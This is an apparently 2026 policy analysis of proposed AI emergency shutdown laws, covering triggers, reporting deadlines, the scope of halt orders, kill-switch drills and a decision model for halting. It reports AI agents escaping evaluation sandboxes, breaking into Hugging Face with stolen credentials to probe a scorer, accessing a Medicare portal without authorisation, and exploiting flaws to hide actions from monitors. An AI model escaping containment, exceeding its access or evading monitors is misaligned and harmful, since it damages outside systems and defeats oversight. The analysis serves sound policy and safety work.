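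The bill's revenue requirement excludes a big developer's newest model only if "such technology" means that particular model. If the phrase means any covered system the company sells, OpenAI or Anthropic would be covered even for a model it had not yet released. The broader reading makes more sense, and the Secretary could adopt it in the annual update of the definitions that the bill requires. A start-up with a powerful model and no sales would not be covered under either reading.

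The AI Kill Switch Act sets a computing threshold measured at current cloud prices, so a fall in those prices would let a developer do more training before the law applied. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead counts operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting up its training. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing, so a model below the limit may eventually do what only models above it can do now.

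### Numbers and words such as "imminent"

If a trigger is a number, developers can tell whether they have reached it and courts can check. However, the number may soon stop measuring what its drafter intended. Until the Californian commission wrote its own rules, the initiative would require companies to give notice of various gains in capability, including an improvement of at least 20% on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, or GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A model that already scores 84% would need a score above 100% to improve by 20%. The best models passed 84% on these tests some time ago, so they could become far more capable without meeting this criterion. The commission could name newer tests, but it would have to keep doing so.

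A trigger written in words goes out of date more slowly, but it lets the official decide during the crisis what those words mean. For instance, Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" steps under the Senate draft (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

"Imminent" is especially awkward because it combines how likely a harm is with how soon it will happen. Suppose tests show that a model on public sale can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A catastrophe may be quite likely within two years but very unlikely this week. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean "about to happen" would refuse to stop the sales, even though each further week adds to the danger.

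The FRONTIER Act gets around this by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that definition only the risk has to be present, and in the example it is present as soon as the model goes on sale. But any catastrophic risk that exists is present in this sense, so "imminent" would hardly limit the Secretary. A better clause would require that the harm could plausibly occur before the ordinary procedure was finished. That possibility is the reason for having an emergency power, and the test would give the court a period of time to apply.

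Drafters also need to consider the standard of evidence. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" means roughly what a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if another reasonable person would disagree. "Compelling" evidence sounds like a much higher standard. An official relying on one disputed report, as in June, might meet the first standard but not the second.

The initiative sensibly combines a written standard with numerical thresholds. The commission would have to define catastrophic harm through published indicators that are "specific enough to provide fair notice and constrain discretion", and review them at least once a year. The initiative supplies interim figures, including 10 deaths, 100 people in hospital, or the loss of essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over a day. In each case, AI activity need only be "imminently likely" to cause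 the harm directly. The commission could therefore act before anyone died, but would have to say which harm it expected and how large.

### The Hugging Face break-in, clause by clause

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Anadolu Agency, the agents were part of an evaluation of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing. They escaped the test environment's restrictions, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to gain access to the platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

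Suppose all the 2026 proposals had already been law.

| Clause | Did the facts satisfy it? | Earliest day for an order or report, and whose knowledge it needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, loss of control | Yes from 11 July, unless the testing exclusion applied | 20 July, OpenAI's |
| AI Kill Switch Act, deaths or damage | No public sign of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | None |
| FRONTIER Act, duty to report an incident | Probably, from 11 July | 20 July, OpenAI's |
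| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Doubtful | 20 July, OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The cause fits, but the size of the risk probably does not | None |
| California's report | Loss of control from 11 July | 20 July, OpenAI's, but perhaps no order if OpenAI was already containing the agents |
| California initiative | Probably, from 11 July | 20 July, OpenAI's |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the hardest to apply, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu Agency concluded that, for this reason, the break-in might not have activated the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had plainly left once they were inside another company's systems. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were still in a structured test. A drafter could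 fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a person or computer outside the test.

The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so the sponsors probably wrote the exclusion without this incident in mind. They introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

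It is also debatable whether the agents pursued an unintended goal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August after investigating the incident that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI had given them a task, and they pursued it by means that nobody had authorised. The bill refers to unintended goals but not unintended means. A court would probably treat breaking into Hugging Face as an unintended goal in itself, but a clause on unauthorised access to other people's systems would avoid the argument.

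The FRONTIER Act separates incidents that a company must report from risks that justify an order. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm. One of those three is any loss of control of a model, which the commentary, written by a non-lawyer, reads as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in, but the Commerce Secretary could have stopped the models only after also finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could have argued that agents able to break into a major platform might attack a hospital next, but a finding needs some evidence that such an attack was likely, not merely possible.

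The cyberattack and the evasion of control are both among the causes named in Anthropic's draft. Nothing public suggests that the agents were about to injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that no recent incident has done harm on that scale.

No clause could have stopped the attack while it was happening, because nobody with the power to invoke it knew whose agents were responsible. By 20 July the attack had been over for a week. An order could have prevented another attack, but OpenAI was already containing the agents.

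A capability trigger could have worked earlier if a test had shown beforehand that the models could break out, but this attack took place during a test. A law that relies on tests to discover dangerous capabilities also needs rules for containing the systems during testing.

### Detection and reporting deadlines

The delay was much longer in the Medicare portal case. OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A trigger covering this kind of unauthorised access would have been useless for at least the first six weeks, because OpenAI itself did not know about it.

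Reporting deadlines don't shorten that first delay, because they usually start when the company finds out. The AI Kill Switch Act would then give it 15 days. California's existing law on frontier models, SB 53, also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act used the same two periods, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. California's report recommends 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

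The difference between these periods would have mattered in both cases. For the Hugging Face break-in, a deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August at 15 days and on 22 July at 48 hours. OpenAI went public within about three days of its finding, so the AI Kill Switch Act's deadline would not have made it disclose sooner. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Its notice of 10 September might have been on time under that deadline, but would have been at least eight days late under a 48-hour one.

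The AI Kill Switch Act would send reports to Homeland Security and exempt any nonpublic information in them from freedom-of-information laws. Under the Act, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare access to Washington on time while the Australian government still knew nothing about it. A drafter could require the company to tell the victim at the same time as the regulator.

A victim may also know about an attack before the developer does. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found the connection to its own agents. The AI Kill Switch Act puts no duty on victims, but it would let the Secretary investigate and subpoena documents. With that power, officials could have made the few companies with capable enough agents search their logs on 16 July. The bill would be better if it required developers to search their logs promptly whenever somebody reported an attack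 that might have come from their systems.

A reporting deadline applies only to events that the law counts as incidents. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Advocates of stricter rules want it to cover events like the recent hackings. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have developers report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Such reports are valuable because they reach the government while the problem is still small.

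### How high to set the threshold

Critics object that a high threshold lets the government act only when a disaster has happened or is about to. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to have more tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom (2026)). According to The News International, reporters described the figures in Anthropic's draft as high standards. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

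Anthropic's threshold does not require anyone to die first, because an imminent risk is enough, but the critics are largely right in practice. Before a disaster, the government would have to show that a model that had so far hurt nobody was about to injure more than 50 people, and the most convincing evidence would usually be harm that had already started.

Anthropic's figures match those in SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, refers to "serious injury to, more than 50 people" and more than $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 uses the definition to decide which risks developers must assess and plan for. It makes sense to reserve that planning for very large disasters, but the same threshold makes less sense as a trigger for a halt, because a model likely to kill 40 people could keep running.

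A low threshold, by contrast, could make halts routine. Random Lengths News mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If every escape permitted a shutdown, officials would have had to consider dozens of shutdowns. Many of the resulting halts would have been wrongful, since false alarms easily outnumber real dangers when real dangers are rare.

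Abuse is a more serious problem than error here. If most large developers have a qualifying incident every few months, an official can nearly always find grounds to stop whichever company he dislikes. The June order, which stopped only one developer's models, shows how this could happen. A high threshold protects against this because few companies would meet it at any one time.

A low threshold could also reduce the evidence that companies find and report, because a company that expects every report to trigger a shutdown has a reason not to examine its logs closely. Fines for failing to report help only if someone outside the company discovers the incident.

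The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this by separating reports from orders. A developer should have to report any escape or successful deception, even a harmless one, because reporting takes little effort and several small incidents may reveal a pattern. An order to stop should require stronger evidence, but not proof of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths. A good test would be clear evidence that a system is attacking outsiders and that its developer has not stopped it. The Hugging Face attack would have met this test while it was under way, if anyone had known who was responsible, but Fable 5 would not have.

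The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets a low threshold but requires the response to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That requirement would prevent some overreaction, but the same official would judge both the incident and what was proportionate to it. The law would protect developers more if it specified which incidents could justify a full shutdown.

### A checklist for a draft trigger

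1. Apply the clause to the Fable 5 jailbreak, the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare access, and write down the first day on which it would have permitted an order. If it never would have, or if it always would have, the drafter should be able to say why that is right.
2. Check that it covers new models with no sales and models that a developer uses only internally.
3. See whether an official can act on evidence of a risk or must wait for an incident. The verb tense often decides this.
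4. If the clause excludes testing, find the point at which the exclusion ends.
5. For each behaviour on the list, ask who would notice it, and what would happen if the system hid it well.
6. For "imminent" and similar words, look for a period of time, a degree of likelihood and a standard of evidence.
7. For each number, find out who updates it and how often, and whether a developer could stay just below it.
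8. Find out when the reporting clock starts, who receives the report, and whether a victim's complaint obliges a developer to check its own systems.
9. Count how many developers would meet the trigger today. If several would, the official should have to explain in writing why the order names only one.

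## Setting what the order can stop, and testing that it works

Once the facts satisfy a trigger, an official still has to tell the developer what to stop. "Shut the model down" is often too vague, because customers may be using one version of a model while staff use a newer one, testers probe it for weaknesses, and a training run produces its successor.

### What an order can reach

| Target | What the order stops | What it leaves running |
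|---|---|---|
| Public deployment | Customers' access to the model | All work inside the company |
| Internal use | Use by staff and by the company's own agents | Customers' access and training, unless the order names them |
| Evaluation runs | Tests of what the model can do, including hacking exercises | Ordinary use |
| A training run | Changes to one model | Versions that already exist |
| Further scaling | Larger runs and more capable successors | Current models |
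| Computing hardware | Everything on the chips or in the data centre | Copies running elsewhere |

An order against public deployment protects people from customers who misuse the model, but it doesn't stop a model from causing harm from inside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation, so cutting off every customer would not have stopped them.

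The public version of a model may be safer than the version its developer tests internally. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards on the company's released products would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI based this judgement on tests it ran itself afterwards, but it is plausible because developers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. OpenAI also warns that a model with strong hacking abilities could cause harm without any malicious user, both during development and after release.

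Stopping a training run can also prevent immediate harm. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the tasks involve running code or using internet tools, the model can damage other people's systems during training.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three abilities a government might need: restricting training, inference (running a trained model), and post-training (refining a model after pretraining). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. If a dangerous model already exists, restricting training is too late, and the order has to restrict inference.

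The AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly allow an emergency order to stop training. It lists four actions that an order may include, and none of them mentions training. The Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that "shut down" covers a training run, or that the list only gives examples, but the developer could dispute both readings on the first day of the emergency. According to Broadband Breakfast, it is also unclear whether the bill would cover an incident that began in internal testing, because the bill applies to systems offered to third parties. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by naming development, deployment and internal use.

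The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. During its pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An emergency order that copies this wording should include an exception for repairs, because developers often fix a dangerous model by training it further, which a full ban would prevent.

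### The measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

The Act describes several ways of restricting a system without turning it off. From the narrowest to the broadest, the measures are roughly these:

1. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
2. Throttle the system by slowing its answers, limiting access or reducing its computing power.
3. Disable or restrict one capability.
4. Suspend the whole system.
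5. Shut it down.

The developer might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

Lieu has complained that the government currently has no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. He describes his bill as "graduated by design", with shutdown as a last resort. But the bill requires companies to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend accounts and shut down, and it mentions throttling and disabling a capability only among the things the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. Unless the rules went further, a company could comply without being able to throttle its model.

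The order must also be "proportionate", but the bill does not make the Secretary try a milder measure first. A drafter could get what Lieu describes by requiring the Secretary to use the least restrictive measure that would contain the danger and to explain in writing why milder ones were rejected.

Disabling a capability cleanly is hard because a model has no separate component for hacking, for example, that an engineer can remove. The developer usually adds a filter that refuses certain requests, but the filter also blocks some innocent ones, as Anthropic's new classifier did in June. If the emergency began because somebody got past the existing filters, officials may reasonably doubt that another will work.

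The power to suspend individual accounts has a different problem, which is that it could reach users who endanger nobody. A company would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service, and those terms forbid many harmless things. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that a government switch over an information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it. This clause lends his warning some support, and limiting the clause to accounts connected with a covered incident would reduce the risk of abuse.

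The company has four further duties or burdens after an order:

- It must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did.
- It must tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable.
- It must confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
- It must then submit to a check of its compliance, which could include an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic review.

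Preserving the weights lets investigators reproduce what went wrong and stops a company from destroying the evidence. But somebody could steal or restart a preserved model, and the bill does not say how the company must store it. The company must complete the first three steps "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours.

A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day. A company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so refusing would make no financial sense. But a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from it would take in more each day than it paid in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably worry such a company more than the fines.

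### Proving that the switch works

A company can say it has a kill switch without ever having used it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to have one, but the audit it describes comes only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order, so the first full test could be a real emergency. The Secretary could also issue the binding rules before publishing the voluntary standards for shutting a system down, because the rules are due within 90 days and the standards within 180.

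The British amendment would require data centre operators to install equipment that lets them comply with a shutdown order and to hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly. After an incident, they would have to take steps to prevent a repeat and set up monitoring before resuming. California's November report proposes that developers demonstrate they can shut down their systems.

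The two approaches test different things. A data centre operator can cut the power even if the developer refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its own software. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its servers and locks its operators out. A software switch on those servers might well fail, but a breaker in the building would still work. However, a data centre may host many customers who have nothing to do with the emergency, and cutting the power would cut them off too. A developer can stop one model and leave the rest running, if it knows where every copy is.

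It may be hard to find everything the order must stop. Powerful models run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). An agent may also hold passwords that let it keep working through other companies' services. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A useful drill would check those credentials as well as the servers, and measure how long the last agent took to stop.

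In June, Anthropic ended public access less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. That is fast enough for many dangers but too slow for an attack already under way, and it does not show how quickly Anthropic could have stopped internal work.

A kill switch is also useless if nobody knows when to use it. Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and urged the industry to concentrate on continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Monitoring is still unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks to be hard to catch, so the results don't show how often ordinary misbehaviour escapes notice. But they suggest that a drill should require the monitors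 to detect the problem, because a drill that begins with a phone call reporting it tests only the response, which is the easier part.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a sensible rule the company has adopted for doubtful cases. When its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has also asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

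### What the companies' own pauses involved

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence of what it takes to stop work inside a laboratory. OpenAI's were the most fully documented.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in, frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Varied by workload; a significant number were still waiting on 18 August | Some code execution, by a more limited route | A check of each workload, and changes to some |
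| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| From 20 September, tool-using work on its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of its defences by AI agents | Repairs, blocked internet access, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

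Each pause was much narrower than a full halt to training at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products continued. Even after the largest run restarted, OpenAI was holding back some smaller experimental runs. An official who ordered the company to halt training would have had to settle dozens of questions about what the order covered during the emergency. It would be better to ask developers in advance for an inventory of their workloads, sorted by whether they can run code, reach the internet or use the most capable models.

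OpenAI had to run its models before it could end its September pause. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed the flaws. A complete halt would have prevented this work, so an order against internal use needs an exception for supervised safety tests in an environment that a second party has checked.

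The September pause also shows that a restart may be weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its research environments and restarted its largest run on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Later tests found further ways out. Perhaps no amount of work in August would have found them all, but OpenAI had both set the conditions for resuming and decided that it met them.

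Outsiders had little chance to check. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

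Anthropic stopped less, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August. Two weeks earlier, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since pausing some training environments is not the same as pausing a model. But a regulator who had relied on the earlier one would have been misled about how safe the company thought its training was.

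Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock-market listings and seemed to be competing to look more careful. That is a reason to discount their accounts somewhat, though the pauses did burden them. OpenAI reported great expense and research delays, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Still, by 1 September the company was about to release Astra, whose training it had partly paused. A leading developer could evidently withstand losing two weeks, but a smaller company that had to stop its only product would find it much harder.

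### Objections to a mandated switch

The best-known security objection is that attackers would target a mandatory switch. The CyberScoop commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip gave the government a built-in way to read private communications, and within a year researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it.

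The Clipper Chip comparison is weaker than it looks. CyberScoop's commentary accepts that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a shutdown switch threatens the availability of a service. More importantly, under the AI Kill Switch Act the company would operate the switch on the Secretary's order, and the bill does not require a direct government connection to the company's servers. Developers can already turn off their own models, so an intruder with enough access to operate the switch could probably take the service down today.

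The objection would be much stronger against a new device that stopped every copy with one command, and the bill does not rule out regulations that require such a device. A good clause would forbid remote government control, require at least two people to approve each use, and make the company practise restoring the service after a false command.

Critics also worry that if banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, shutting down one model could cause the sort of disaster the law is meant to prevent. This is the most serious objection. There was a mild example in June, when Legion LegalTech lost the model on which it had built its platform. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups, but only when writing the rules. It does not require hospitals or grid operators to have working backups. Operators should probably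 have that duty, because a model can also fail in an ordinary outage.

CyberScoop's commentary adds that foreign governments would avoid American systems that Washington could switch off. But the Commerce Department cut off foreign users in June without such a law, so customers abroad already face this risk. A statute with clear conditions might worry them less than the present uncertainty.

Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. The Hugging Face break-in, which was over before anyone had identified the agents, supports this doubt. He also predicts that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. As an example, he blames years of approvals for holding back the American commercial drone industry, but those approvals were a form of licensing, not an emergency power.

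The bill would have been better if its sponsors had revised the testing exclusion after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that change, an identical event might not trigger the new power, as Tom's Hardware also concluded. This is a better criticism than Reason's, that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", because the bill was drafted on 13 July, before the disclosure.

The sponsors' main reply to the charge of haste is that, as Lieu wrote, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." By August he was citing further unauthorised hacks as a reason to pass the bill within the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The sponsors also deny that they want to slow the technology down. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). These are good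 answers to people who oppose any such power, but they do not address the complaints about backups and testing, which would require changes to the bill's text.

### What a national order cannot reach

A government can enforce an order only against companies it can punish. An American order would not bind a Chinese developer, and critics conclude that it would only put American developers at a disadvantage. Representative Brett Guthrie, who supports a kill switch but opposes a moratorium, said in October that "China's not going to stop", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

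The argument that a halt would let China catch up counts heavily against a long national moratorium and much less against a short order that stops one system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap may have changed since then, but against a lead of even a few months, the 18 days of the June order or the 11 days of OpenAI's September pause are a modest loss.

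A country can also act against hardware in its own territory, whoever owns the model. Under the British amendment, a minister could shut down a data centre in Britain running a foreign developer's system. The developer could then serve its customers from abroad, so the order would work best against a system that was doing something specific to that data centre or needed its chips.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. An order could stop the developer from releasing more weights, but it could not recall those people have already downloaded. For open models, the power is therefore useful mainly before publication.

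Barnett and colleagues consider what authorities could do if a rogue system had already spread. If it was running in a few known data centres, they could find it, perhaps through its network addresses, and turn it off fairly easily. But if it had spread to personal computers, tracking it down might be "effectively impossible". As last resorts, they suggest researching options such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. Both would do enormous damage and might not work, which is a strong argument for acting early and protecting the model's weights.

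Most of the groundwork they propose concerns chips, because the most capable models need thousands of them. They rate how close each tool is to being usable:

| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; controls at data centre level; limiting the release of open models |
| Medium: significant work needed | Gathering chips into declared data centres; securing model weights |
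| Low: no working prototype, or important details undefined | Chips that report their own location; usage rules built into chips; monitoring personal computers |

Governments could therefore start on inspections and shipment records now, but usage rules built into chips would take longer. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank wants them secured against determined attempts to bypass them. The security objection would also apply most strongly to a licence system, because anyone who took control of it could disable chips across the world.

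MIRI's draft treaty goes far beyond an emergency power. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and some models released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, already exceeded it. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and check how people used them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. In the near term, the verification tools may be more useful than the ban, because a government that agreed to halt a particular system would need a way to show a rival that it had done so.

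Chatham House suggests a less ambitious route, in which governments would settle the scope, obligations and enforcement of an agreement before a crisis and leave the approval for later. They could also agree on "red lines", such as AI help with designing biological weapons, that would trigger a planned response. Some of this would not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Chatham House also wants emergency back-channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, because large multilateral meetings are too slow for a crisis.

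After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. American officials could use such a channel to tell Beijing that a system in a Chinese data centre was attacking American networks, and ask China to shut it down. China could refuse, or could want evidence American intelligence agencies were unwilling to share. But an attack by a runaway system can easily look like an attack by the state that hosts it, and that state might avoid retaliation by quickly denying responsibility and offering to shut the system down.

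## Weighing speed against a second check

Requiring a second opinion before an emergency halt order prevents some wrongful halts, but it delays every justified halt and blocks a few altogether. A simple numerical model can show roughly how large these effects could be, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody yet knows how often regulators would misjudge a suspected AI danger.

### One body or two

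Suppose the authorities learn of 1,000 suspected incidents, and 20 of them involve a real danger. Each body that reviews them identifies 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases as dangerous. Suppose also that the bodies' errors are independent, so one body's mistake about a case doesn't make another body more likely to misjudge it.

| Who can order a halt | Real dangers stopped (of 20) | Harmless systems halted (of 980) | Share of halts that are justified |
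|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two bodies that must agree | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Two bodies that can each act alone | 19.8 | 186.2 | 10% |

Suppose two bodies each judge a system correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both must agree to a halt, they stop a real danger 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and halt a harmless system 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If either can act alone, a real danger escapes only when both miss it (1%), but a harmless system keeps running only when both clear it (81%).

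A single body that judges nine in ten cases correctly still gets most of its halts wrong, because harmless cases outnumber real dangers by 49 to 1.

Economists have studied this trade-off in organisations that choose between projects. People sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that an organisation's structure affects how those errors combine. In a *polyarchy*, as *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) explains the term, a project goes ahead if at least one member approves it. In a *hierarchy*, every member has to approve, so the organisation accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees in which a project needs more than one approval but not everyone's.

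When two bodies must both agree to a halt, they form a hierarchy for approving it. They also form a polyarchy for keeping the system running, because either body can do that by refusing to agree. Adding a second signature therefore makes it easier for a dangerous system to continue, even if the drafter meant it as a neutral safeguard.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a wrongful halt. Compared with relying on a single body, requiring two to agree avoids 88.2 wrongful halts but misses 1.8 more real dangers. Requiring agreement is therefore better if a missed danger is less than 49 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Above that, it is better to let either body order a halt alone. On these numbers, relying on a single body is never better than both alternatives. But the comparison ignores the time a second opinion takes, which is the main objection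 to requiring one.

### When to act before checking

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, given what the official knows now. Let *D* be the extra harm from waiting for the check, and *C* the cost of a wrongful halt until the check is finished. Halting at once saves *D* if the danger is real and wastes *C* if it is not, so the official should act at once if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

American judges use similar reasoning when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote that the judge has to act on an incomplete record and should choose the less harmful mistake. He expressed this in a formula of the same form, which he offered as an aid to analysis and not as a new legal standard, since judges usually can't put figures on the harms. He also noted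 that harm to third parties belongs in the calculation. For an AI system with millions of users, third parties could easily bear most of *C*.

In the model, 18 of the single body's 116 halts are justified, so *p* is about 0.155 and *D* must exceed about 5.4 times *C*. For an official who knew only that somebody had reported an incident, *p* would be 0.02, and *D* would have to exceed 49 times *C*.

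Suppose an AI agent may be breaking into company networks and doing $20 million of damage a day. A check would take five days, and halting the whole service would cost its users and developer $10 million a day. Over those five days, *D* is $100 million and *C* is $50 million. *D* is only twice *C*, so the official should wait for the check, even though the suspected attack would do more damage each day than the halt would cost.

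The answer changes if the official can cut off only the agent's internet tools. Suppose this costs $1 million a day and prevents 60% of the damage. The official would risk $5 million to save $60 million, a ratio of 12 to 1, so acting at once makes sense. A full halt would be better than the partial one only if waiting would allow more than about $610 million of damage. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to be able to disable single capabilities. The AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly require this.

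If the check took one day instead of five, *C* would fall to $10 million, but *D* would also fall, to $20 million, because the wait would be shorter. The ratio would still be 2 to 1. A quicker check favours acting first only when most of the damage comes early. If the agent did $80 million of its damage on the first day, *D* would be eight times *C* and the official should halt the whole service immediately. Either way, a shorter check reduces the total loss.

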